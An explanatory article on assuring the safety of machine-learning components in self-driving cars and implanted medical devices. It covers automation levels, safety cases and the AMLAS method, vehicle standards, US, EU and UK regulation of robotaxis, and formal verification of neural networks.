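# Safety assurance of machine learning in autonomous vehicles and implanted medical devices, and the conditions for trust and human control

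## Learned components in cars and implants, and why they are hard to assure

An embedded system is a computer that does sensing or control inside a larger physical device, such as a pacemaker or a car's anti-lock brakes. Its limits on time, memory and power are fixed and strict. A braking controller that produces the right answer half a second late has failed, and many implants must run for years on a battery that only a surgeon can replace.

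Engineers traditionally wrote the behaviour of cars and implants as rules. Cars, and to a lesser extent implants, now also contain learned components, which are parts of the software, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fit to data. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers supply examples, such as street images with every pedestrian marked, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs mostly match the marks. The device then applies the network to unmarked images. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* that nobody defines the function's objective directly, so the examples take the place of a definition.

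### From sensor to action

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as repeating a cycle of four steps, which are sense, understand, decide and act. In their example of the first two, a barometer senses air pressure, and the system derives altitude from it after correcting for the weather. Sensed and derived properties together form a world model, which the system uses to choose its action. The action changes the world, and the next cycle starts from there. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use a shorter loop (sense, plan, act) and observe that neural networks do much of the sensing, while more traditional software usually does the planning. Exceptions include an experimental Nvidia car in which one network handled everything from camera to steering.

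An autonomous car must detect a person in its path, or a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. Its cameras and other sensors supply raw measurements, a network turns them into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a planner uses the list to brake or drive on. Failing to brake for a person is a hazard, a system state that can lead to harm. Rueß and Burton note that braking hard when nothing is in the way can also cause severe harm.

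Detecting people on the road includes expecting people who are not yet visible. In January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child suffered minor injuries. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation and reported that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles on the street (NHTSA, 2026). No camera can see a child behind an SUV, but those surroundings would make a careful driver slow down.

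The second example is an implant that must decide from a heart or brain signal whether to treat. A defibrillator under the skin measures the heart's electrical activity and must distinguish a lethal rhythm from a fast heartbeat caused by exercise. A stimulator for epilepsy detects the first signs of a seizure and delivers a pulse of current. Both are adaptive implants, devices that measure the body and change their own treatment in response. A designer can write the decision as a rule (treat if the rate stays above a threshold for a set number of beats) or fit it to recordings from earlier patients. Either way, the detector has a miss rate, the share of real arrhythmias or seizures it fails to report. It also produces false alarms, which in a defibrillator can cause a painful, unneeded shock that the patient has no chance to refuse.

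### Who watches the road

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from *J3016* (2021), a standard published by the engineering society SAE International. It divides driving into steering and speed control, noticing and responding to objects and events, and taking over when something fails. A feature's level of automation depends on which of these tasks the system does and which the driver does.

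| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must respond when the system asks |
| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

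Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car may steer itself for an hour, but the human must still supervise throughout. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes this as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 4, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. Anyone on board is a passenger, even in the driver's seat, and if the ADS cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help, such as a stop at the roadside.

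These levels describe the roles that designers intend, and SAE International calls them technical rather than legal. They do not determine who pays after a crash or what people actually do. SAE International says a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The same network could be used in a Level 2 car and a Level 4 car, but the case for its safety would differ, because at Level 2 the argument depends on a human catching its errors. An implant has no official level, but in daily life it is closer to Level 4, because a clinician adjusts the settings at a visit and between visits nobody reviews each decision before the device acts.

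### The chain that engineers rely on

In conventional safety engineering, each step traces back to the one before it. For the school bus, the hazard might be that the car passes the bus while children are crossing. The engineers then derive the requirement that the car stop and stay stopped until the lights are off and the stop arm has folded in. A design assigns parts of that duty to the sensors, the detector and the planner. Programmers write code for each part, and testers check the code against the requirement. A reviewer can therefore trace any line of code to the reason it is there, and any hazard to what guards against it. Verification checks the system against its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements fit the real need.

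Standards such as ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software build on this kind of discipline. Rueß and Burton write that it assumes a responsible human to fall back on, behaviour that is repeatable enough to test, a well-defined environment, and a complete and correct specification before the system goes into operation. Automation by itself need not violate these assumptions. London's Docklands Light Railway runs automated trains, and McDermid and colleagues write that it has a good safety record. Unlike a city street, though, the railway has barriers to keep people off its tracks and a signalling system to control the traffic.

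Rueß and Burton also write down what success would look like for automatic emergency braking. Let S be the set of situations known to be safe, and let EB be the braking function. The engineers then have to show that

EB(S) ⊆ S,

which means that braking, from any situation in S, always leaves the car in a situation that is still in S. For a simple controller an engineer can sometimes prove such a statement outright. A car with learned perception poses a further problem, since the braking function never receives the true situation. It receives the world model, and a pedestrian who is missing from the model is missing from the proof as well.

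### Where learning breaks the chain

Learned components are hard to assure partly because their requirements are hard to specify. People understand "brake for pedestrians", but no one has written a complete definition of a pedestrian in terms a camera could use, one that includes a child in a costume and a man carrying a mattress but excludes a figure on a billboard. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. The paper attributes the gap to unpredictable surroundings, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people, who fill in unstated details from context, to machines that lack that context. It describes a pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon, since no single pixel value corresponds to one. *Methods and Tools for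 the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues of a 2024 seminar of safety engineers, identifies the same problem in validating a formal model, a mathematical description of the requirements a component must fulfil. Safety requirements concern things with meanings, while networks operate on pixels, and the report lists the mapping between the two as an open challenge.

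Reading a neural network's code does little to make up for the lack of a full specification. The code is mostly multiplication and addition, and the behaviour depends on the weights, which can number in the millions. No single weight implements "stay stopped while the arm is out", so a reviewer cannot trace that requirement to a specific piece of code. Hand-written software can also be hard to understand. Rueß and Burton cite a 2011 NASA study of the software that controlled acceleration in a vehicle. NASA's engineers found that parts of the program might read the same sensor data at conflicting moments, and they judged the software "untestable". They could still locate the suspect mechanism by analysing the program, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

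Assurance then depends largely on testing, and networks are usually scored by their average accuracy. Suppose a test set holds 100,000 images, and 100 of them show a person in a wheelchair half hidden by a parked car. A network that misses all 100 and gets everything else right scores 99.9%. Real failures can depend on even rarer combinations of conditions. Rueß and Burton describe a fatal crash that involved a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, and a particular height and angle of the truck relative to the car. Accuracy per image also leaves out how the rest of the vehicle uses the network's output. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame may be harmless if the error is corrected in the next, but missing them for two seconds can be fatal. Troubitsyna and colleagues therefore regard a "safety metric" for a learned component as a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole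 system and a component's metrics can only measure its performance. Someone must still work out how well the component has to perform for the system to be safe.

Testers of ordinary software can often infer how it will handle untested inputs from its behaviour on similar ones. If a rule treats every heart rate above 180 beats per minute alike, they can learn most of what they need by checking 179, 180, 181 and a few higher values. They can't safely make the same inference about neural networks. Rueß and Burton cite experiments in which changing a single pixel caused an image classifier to give the wrong answer. An attacker has to search for that pixel, so the experiments give little indication of how often rain or dirt on a lens would have the same effect. But they do show that a network can classify one image correctly and a nearly identical one incorrectly. Researchers use robustness proofs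 to try to rule out such errors.

Another difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and what the model meets in use. New situations keep arising on roads, and engineers often choose learning because they cannot list them all in advance. Two Waymo recalls from 2026 show conditions that cause trouble. In one, NHTSA (2026) describes software that could slow a car and then drive it into standing water on a higher-speed road. In the other, according to NHTSA, cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Whatever the software fault was, Waymo's interim response in both cases was to narrow the operating conditions, with tighter weather limits in the first and restricted freeway driving in the second. That helps only while the car stays within its limits, and McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that it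 always will. In implants, the shift is slower. Scar tissue grows around an electrode, a lead moves, or the patient starts a new drug, and the signal drifts away from the recordings on which engineers trained the detector.

Finally, safety evidence can become out of date whenever the software changes. When engineers edit one rule, they can trace which requirements it serves and repeat the tests for those requirements. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, which makes it hard to know which tests to repeat. Training also involves randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce networks that fail on different images. A retrained network can perform better on average and still make errors in cases the old one handled correctly.

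The school-bus failures show that changing one part of a car's software can cause a failure in another. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, some cars that were stopping for a school bus computed that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo does not state whether the predictor was a learned component, so the case is stronger evidence about how parts interact than about retraining. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

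In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's remedy had worked, because most of the school bus violations had come after the company said the fix was complete, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. The original fault may not have caused all of them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government, described one incident from January 2026 in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and asked a remote assistant in another state whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Correcting the software's priorities would not prevent a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

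Specialists disagree about how much of traditional safety engineering still applies to learned components. Rueß and Burton argue that traditional techniques do not apply to self-learning systems in open environments. McDermid and colleagues hold that the established principles still apply, such as finding any single fault that could make the whole system fail, but that engineers need to add to them. These positions are closer than they sound, since Rueß and Burton would also keep proven methods for the predictable parts of a system. They also describe ways to make the problem smaller, such as restricting what the learned component may do or placing a conventionally built runtime monitor beside it, but they expect such measures to suffice only for a small class of systems. An implant with one learned detector and a few possible treatments probably fits that class much better than a robotaxi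 does.

### Safety, assurance and trust

All of these difficulties concern assurance, which differs from safety. Safety depends on how much harm the device will do in use. Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that the harm will stay acceptably low in a stated use. Engineers often set out the result in a written safety case. A network might be safer than any human driver even if nobody can show it, and extensive test results don't guarantee that a car is safe. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* explains the purpose of assurance using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between decisions made with known consequences, with known probabilities, or with neither. Assurance can rarely establish exactly what a learned component will do, so it aims to establish the probabilities, so that people don't have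 to decide without them.

Trustworthiness is likewise distinct from trust. A system is trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, whereas trust is a person's attitude and can form on very little evidence. Fifty smooth rides will reassure most passengers but provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in a million trips. A patient whose defibrillator has never fired has even less evidence to go on. Calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation, therefore requires better evidence than personal experience can provide.

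Proofs and tests cover only the properties, people and conditions that someone thought to include, so a system can pass both even if most of its misses affect one group of people. A driver, clinician or remote assistant may catch some of those failures, but only if they have the time and means to act and know something about the system's weaknesses, which they have to learn from the same proofs and tests.

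## Safety requirements and the written safety argument

A safety case starts from a hazard, which engineers must turn into a requirement specific enough to test. For a learned component, they must do this before training, because the requirement also determines what data to collect. Researchers at the University of York devised a procedure for the whole task, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each of which produces evidence and a piece of the written argument.

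| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's job | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements on the model, with a check that they match the component's |
| 3. Data | Requirements on the model | Requirements on the data, with reasons; separate data sets for development, internal tests and verification |
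| 4. Learning | Development and internal test data; requirements on the model | A chosen model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The chosen model; verification data; requirements on the model | Results on data that the developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; system and environment descriptions; the hardware specification | A list of assumptions about use, hardware checks, test results from the assembled system |

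The stages form a loop. If verification shows that a model fails in fog, the engineers may have to rewrite a requirement and collect more images taken in fog.

### From a crossing to a number

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through the requirements, data and learning stages of an earlier version of the method for a hypothetical self-driving car. The car drives on UK roads in daylight, at up to 60 km/h in town, and its camera takes 30 images a second. The hazard is that it fails to stop for someone on a crossing. The car is therefore required to stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would apply to any car, with or without machine learning.

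Two assumptions keep the example manageable: people cross only at crossings, and anyone within a metre of a crossing intends to cross. The second is cautious, but the first would exclude the child who ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica.

Three numerical requirements for the detector follow from the requirement on the car. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing. It may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five and must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

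The 50 metres comes from braking. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road takes off about 20 km/h every second, so a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds. At constant deceleration the stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a,

and with v = 16.7 m/s and a = 5.6 m/s² this gives 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far the car would travel in three seconds if it did not slow down at all. The larger number may still be the better requirement, because it leaves 1.5 seconds at full speed for the software to become sure of what it sees, or lets the car brake half as hard. But the stated reason does not support it. A reader can discover this only because the reason is written down, which is much of the point of a safety case.

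The limit is one miss in five frames because the car's computer may be too slow to find every object in every frame, and because the component that receives the detections ignores changes that last a single frame. The limit does not restrict how many misses can occur in a row. Misses are not independent, since a pedestrian half hidden by a lamp post in one frame is usually still half hidden in the next. Missing five particular frames in a row is therefore more likely than the 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, that would apply if each frame had an independent 20% chance of a miss. A detector could miss 20 frames in a row, find the pedestrian in the next 80, and still average one miss in five. The car would cover 11 metres during those 20 frames. A safer requirement would also limit the number of successive misses.

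Paterson and colleagues derive the per-frame requirements for a stop-sign detector from a target for the whole car. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. They then use the frame rate, and the rule by which the car combines frames, to work out a figure per frame. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and may report a sign that is not there in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, an error rate just under 1% would still produce a false report about every three or four seconds. The requirement makes sense only if the software that processes the detector's output filters these out, so engineers have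 to revisit it whenever that software changes.

Arithmetic links these numbers, but people choose the starting values. No formula determines how many missed signs are acceptable or whether 50 centimetres is enough margin for a pedestrian. Similarly, someone with clinical knowledge has to decide how many unneeded shocks an implanted defibrillator may deliver for each lethal rhythm it would otherwise miss.

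Engineers need more judgement at stage 2, when they translate the component's requirements into a score that machine-learning tools can compute. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. They warn that a single threshold can rarely represent safety. In their example, a model can make up for extra misses with fewer false detections. Engineers who use the score must therefore show that any model reaching the threshold also meets the three requirements that the score replaced.

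### From the number to the data

A requirement on the detector implies requirements on its training data, which AMLAS groups under four properties. The data should be relevant to the place of use, complete in the range of conditions they cover, accurately labelled, and balanced across object classes.

Gauerhof and colleagues require images of the types of crossing found in the UK, taken from a car's point of view. The images must include a sufficient range of weather, pedestrians, partial views and distances to the crossing, and show the effects of wear, such as a scratched lens. Labellers must draw a box around each pedestrian that contains the whole body and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the tightest possible box. This rule follows from the 50 centimetre limit, because if a label cuts off an arm, a model can appear to place the person correctly while breaking the limit.

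They then checked JAAD, a public data set of videos filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe, against the list. Its image resolution and camera position were acceptable. But it had no pelican crossings (a common British type with pedestrian-operated signals), no umbrellas or waterproof jackets, nobody running, and no fog, although fog was within the car's operational design domain. Most of the pedestrians were also very close to the car, so the videos offered little evidence about detection at 50 metres.

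A network trained on JAAD had a miss rate of 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, averaged over settings that tolerate different numbers of false alarms. The rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. People look smaller when they are further away, so the network performed worst at the distances where detection mattered most for meeting the requirement. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the limit of one miss in five frames because they had no software to track the detector's output across frames.

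The exercise showed that the data set was unfit for the job, but it did not establish what a fit one would contain, because most of the completeness requirements depend on the word "sufficient". Listing the conditions does not solve this. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues list three or four levels each of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations before anyone varies the road or the traffic. They require samples of every viable combination, and engineers must decide which are viable and how many images each one needs. The paper lists the safety justification for such data requirements as one of the method's open questions.

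### Choosing, checking and installing the model

A team usually trains many candidate models, and several may meet the requirements. One may miss fewer signs, while another may raise fewer false alarms. The team picks one and, under AMLAS, records the reason for its choice.

A separate team should then verify the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues want these data to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. This makes the test better at finding faults, but its failure rate is then not an estimate of the failure rate on the road. For some properties, engineers can add a mathematical proof.

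Deployment can invalidate part of this work. The computer in a car may only be able to run a compressed version of the model, with its weights stored at lower precision, so the engineers have to repeat the verification on that computer. They also record their assumptions about the sensors, hardware and surroundings, and specify monitors to detect when an assumption fails. The list of hazards is never final, because use can reveal new ones. Clinical use of a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer showed that it correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, so the developers had to return to the hazard analysis at the start of the process.

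Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the first two stages were the hardest because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. These applications are good evidence that teams can follow the method, but they don't show that the resulting systems harm fewer people. Paterson and colleagues say that they are still evaluating how well the method works. Their version mainly covers models trained on labelled examples for perception and prediction.

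### Joining the evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. A goal is a claim, and a strategy explains how smaller goals together support it. At the bottom are solutions, which are pieces of evidence. Other boxes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, use a similar scheme, in which an argument is the rule that links a claim to its evidence. A fragment of a case for the pedestrian detector might look like this:

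- Goal: The detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Context: UK roads, in daylight.
  - Assumption: The hazard analysis has found all the requirements that apply to the detector.
  - Strategy: Argue separately about the requirements, the data, the model and its deployment.
    - Goal: The data include enough pedestrians at the distance where the car must decide to stop.
      - Solution: A count of labelled pedestrians by distance from the car.

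With JAAD as the data set, the last goal has no adequate solution, and a reader can trace this gap up to the main claim. The diagram helps much less with the assumption, because if the hazard analysis overlooked something, the car can be dangerous even when every box below is sound.

AMLAS supplies argument patterns with blanks for a project's details. The patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

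### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She discussed the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe because it had flown for about 30 years. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe.

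Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to this kind of criticism in 2020 with Assurance 2.0, a revision of the safety case. It requires the writers to include doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, in the argument itself. For each defeater, the writers must rebut it with evidence, change the claim, or openly accept the doubt as a remaining risk. Two defeaters for the crossing argument would be "the stated braking rate gives 25 metres, not 50" and "misses may come in long runs".

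Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure for this is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ],

where C is the claim and E the evidence. Let C be "the detector works at 50 metres" and E a good score on images of people standing close to the car. A detector that fails at 50 metres could earn that score almost as easily as one that works there. The ratio is then close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the score adds almost nothing to the case, however impressive it looks. This is a direct answer to Leveson, because it asks of each result whether an unsafe system would have produced it too.

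A record of doubts about the safety argument is only a partial safeguard, because it can include only doubts that someone thought of and was willing to write down. A developer with a launch date has a motive to record few of them, so the record's usefulness depends largely on whether someone outside the project can add to it.

Simon Burton's objection would apply even if developers were honest. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which he co-wrote, identifies three sources of doubt in a safety argument. The context may be wrong, for example if the description of the roads leaves out a type of crossing. The evidence may be wrong, for example if a mislabelled image hides a miss. The inference from the evidence to the context may also fail, because even accurate results on the test images may not carry over to the street. Engineers can reduce all three kinds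 of doubt, and keep reducing them with data from use, but Burton does not expect them to eliminate any. These doubts would exist without a safety case, so they are no reason to abandon it. However, a safety case cannot by itself settle whether to release a car, because somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

Lee and colleagues argue that safety cases are especially hard to make for newer systems. Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of large general-purpose models, however, often discover what a model can do only after training it. A company that builds on another firm's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, so a safety case written for one version may no longer describe the product in use.

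### When one model does the driving

Some experimental cars now use models of this newer kind. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and a commentary in words. The crossing argument relied on a separate detector whose misses engineers could count. A single model that maps images to driving need not produce a separate list of pedestrians, so it is not obvious how to apply a requirement such as "no more than one miss in five frames".

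In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for SimLingo. Most of their changes concern the instructions given to the model. An order to reverse may be harmless in an empty car park but deadly with a pedestrian behind the car. Unlike an ordinary detector's case, this one therefore needs a goal that the model rejects dangerous instructions. It also has a goal that the model accepts safe ones. Yu and colleagues turned both goals into reusable argument patterns and divided them by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or waiting at an intersection.

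The safety case for SimLingo also required an extended hazard analysis. The usual analysis covers what happens when a function fails and how severe, likely and controllable the result is. It doesn't cover instructions that the car ought to follow, so the extended version adds "safe events", which describe the expected result of obeying a safe instruction. The goal of accepting safe instructions is justified partly on the grounds that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points in its simulator. This reason concerns only simulator performance, so a safety case for a real car would need a better one.

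The case's perception goal is that SimLingo can process information from its camera properly. This is vague compared with 50 metres and one frame in five, and Yu and colleagues concentrate on developing the instruction goals. The case also applies only to a simulator, in which pedestrians move at random. It is a useful extension for cars that take spoken or written orders, but it does not solve the problem of the missing detector. One option is to set requirements for the whole car's behaviour, such as how often it stops in time at a simulated crossing, but engineers could then no longer trace a failure to the part that caused it.

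### What the standards require

Four documents each cover part of the problem for road vehicles, as the crossing example shows. Suppose first that a memory fault corrupts the detector's output and the car drives on. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers this case because it deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation occurs and whether the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development and testing. Nobody on board a driverless car can brake, which removes one of the usual grounds for a lower level.

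ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even when every part works as designed, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in fog. It also covers foreseeable misuse. It requires developers to search for the conditions that trigger such harm, reduce the risk from those they know, and argue that the risk from those they have not found is acceptably low. It is often the more relevant standard for learned perception, because a network can miss someone without malfunctioning.

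Neither standard explains in detail how to handle training data or a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements on the AI system, data set preparation, verification, monitoring after release and an assurance argument. Its coverage resembles that of AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues say supported this guidance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard.

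UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle. First published in 2020 and in its third edition since 2023, it requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, including people who behave unpredictably and changes after release. It also requires independent assessment and in-service measurements that could show a claim is false, which is similar to recording defeaters. It does not prescribe a particular technology.

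None of the four standards specifies how many pedestrians a detector may miss. They require developers to choose and justify a limit, so two companies could follow the same standards and set different limits.

### Who has to be convinced

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no official has to accept a safety case before the first sale. NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, the maker declares that its vehicle meets all that apply, and the agency may investigate afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explained.

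Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, is a difficult case for this arrangement. Tesla began offering rides in it in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the car has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors, yet Tesla had certified that it complies with every applicable standard. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards do not apply to such a car.

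On 10 September NHTSA followed up with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million. One request concerned the federal brake standard, which requires a foot control. Others dealt with mirrors and with turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel rotates. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car, which could conflict with the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

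Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that Tesla's public filing in response was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Passengers and independent engineers therefore cannot examine the argument Tesla gave the regulator. In October, while the inquiry was still open, Tesla's engineering chief said the company aimed to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

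A company can also petition NHTSA for approval first. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did so and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). NHTSA has begun eight revisions of its standards, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but the existing rules apply until it finishes.

The dispute is about equipment. If NHTSA accepts all of Tesla's answers, it will have established that a car may lawfully lack a brake pedal, but not how often the software misses a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a separate file on driving behaviour, records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed past schools, supported by three links to video footage. The agency opened the file on 9 October to decide whether an investigation is warranted.

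In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker may sell it. For fully automated vehicles, EU rules from 2022 require the authority to examine the maker's safety analysis, audit its safety management and test the vehicle. Many countries outside the EU also apply UN vehicle regulations, though the United States does not. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is not watching the road. The UN's vehicle forum planned to adopt a much broader regulation on automated driving in 2026, and the draft requires makers to present a safety case.

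Approval in advance lets an outsider raise doubts before anyone is at risk, which self-certification does not guarantee. It does not make those doubts easier to resolve, because an approval authority reading the crossing argument faces the same questions about 50 metres, one frame in five and "sufficient" fog as the engineers who wrote it, probably with less time and less access to the data.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may drive itself on the road. The government's safety principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Comparing a car with careful and competent drivers requires knowing how often they crash, but ordinary crash statistics also include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking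 at a phone.

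## Proving properties of a neural network

Some claims in a safety case can rest on a mathematical proof instead of a test score. Formal verification is the search for such proofs. An engineer supplies a trained network f, a set X of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) violates it. If the verifier runs out of time first, the result is inconclusive.

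The set X usually contains too many inputs to test one by one, and often infinitely many. A proof covers all of them, including those between test points, but the engineer must describe X and the condition in terms of the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

A common choice of property is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if

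label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ.

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input value. If x is a photograph, the property means that no combination of changes to the pixel values, each of at most δ, alters the network's decision. X is then a small box around that photograph, with one dimension per pixel value.

### A proof by hand

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take a network with one input x, two such units and one output y:

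h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The task is to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore shows only that their sum lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough to prove the claim, even though the network satisfies it. This bound is too loose because h₁ is positive only when x is positive and h₂ only when x is negative, so the two are never large together.

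Splitting the problem at x = 0 recovers that fact. For x from 0 to 1, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is zero and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input, which completes the proof. This procedure, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and bounds each part separately.

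A better bound would have made the split unnecessary. The verifier can bound each unit with a straight line in x instead of a range. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. This method is called linear bound propagation. In a deep network, the lines fit less well and the slack builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers generally combine this method with splitting.

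### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU is undecided over X if its input can be positive for some members of X and negative for others. Once a verifier assumes a sign for every undecided unit, the network only multiplies and adds. As *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains, the question then reduces to linear programming, which computers solve quickly. But each undecided unit has two possible signs, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Twenty units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

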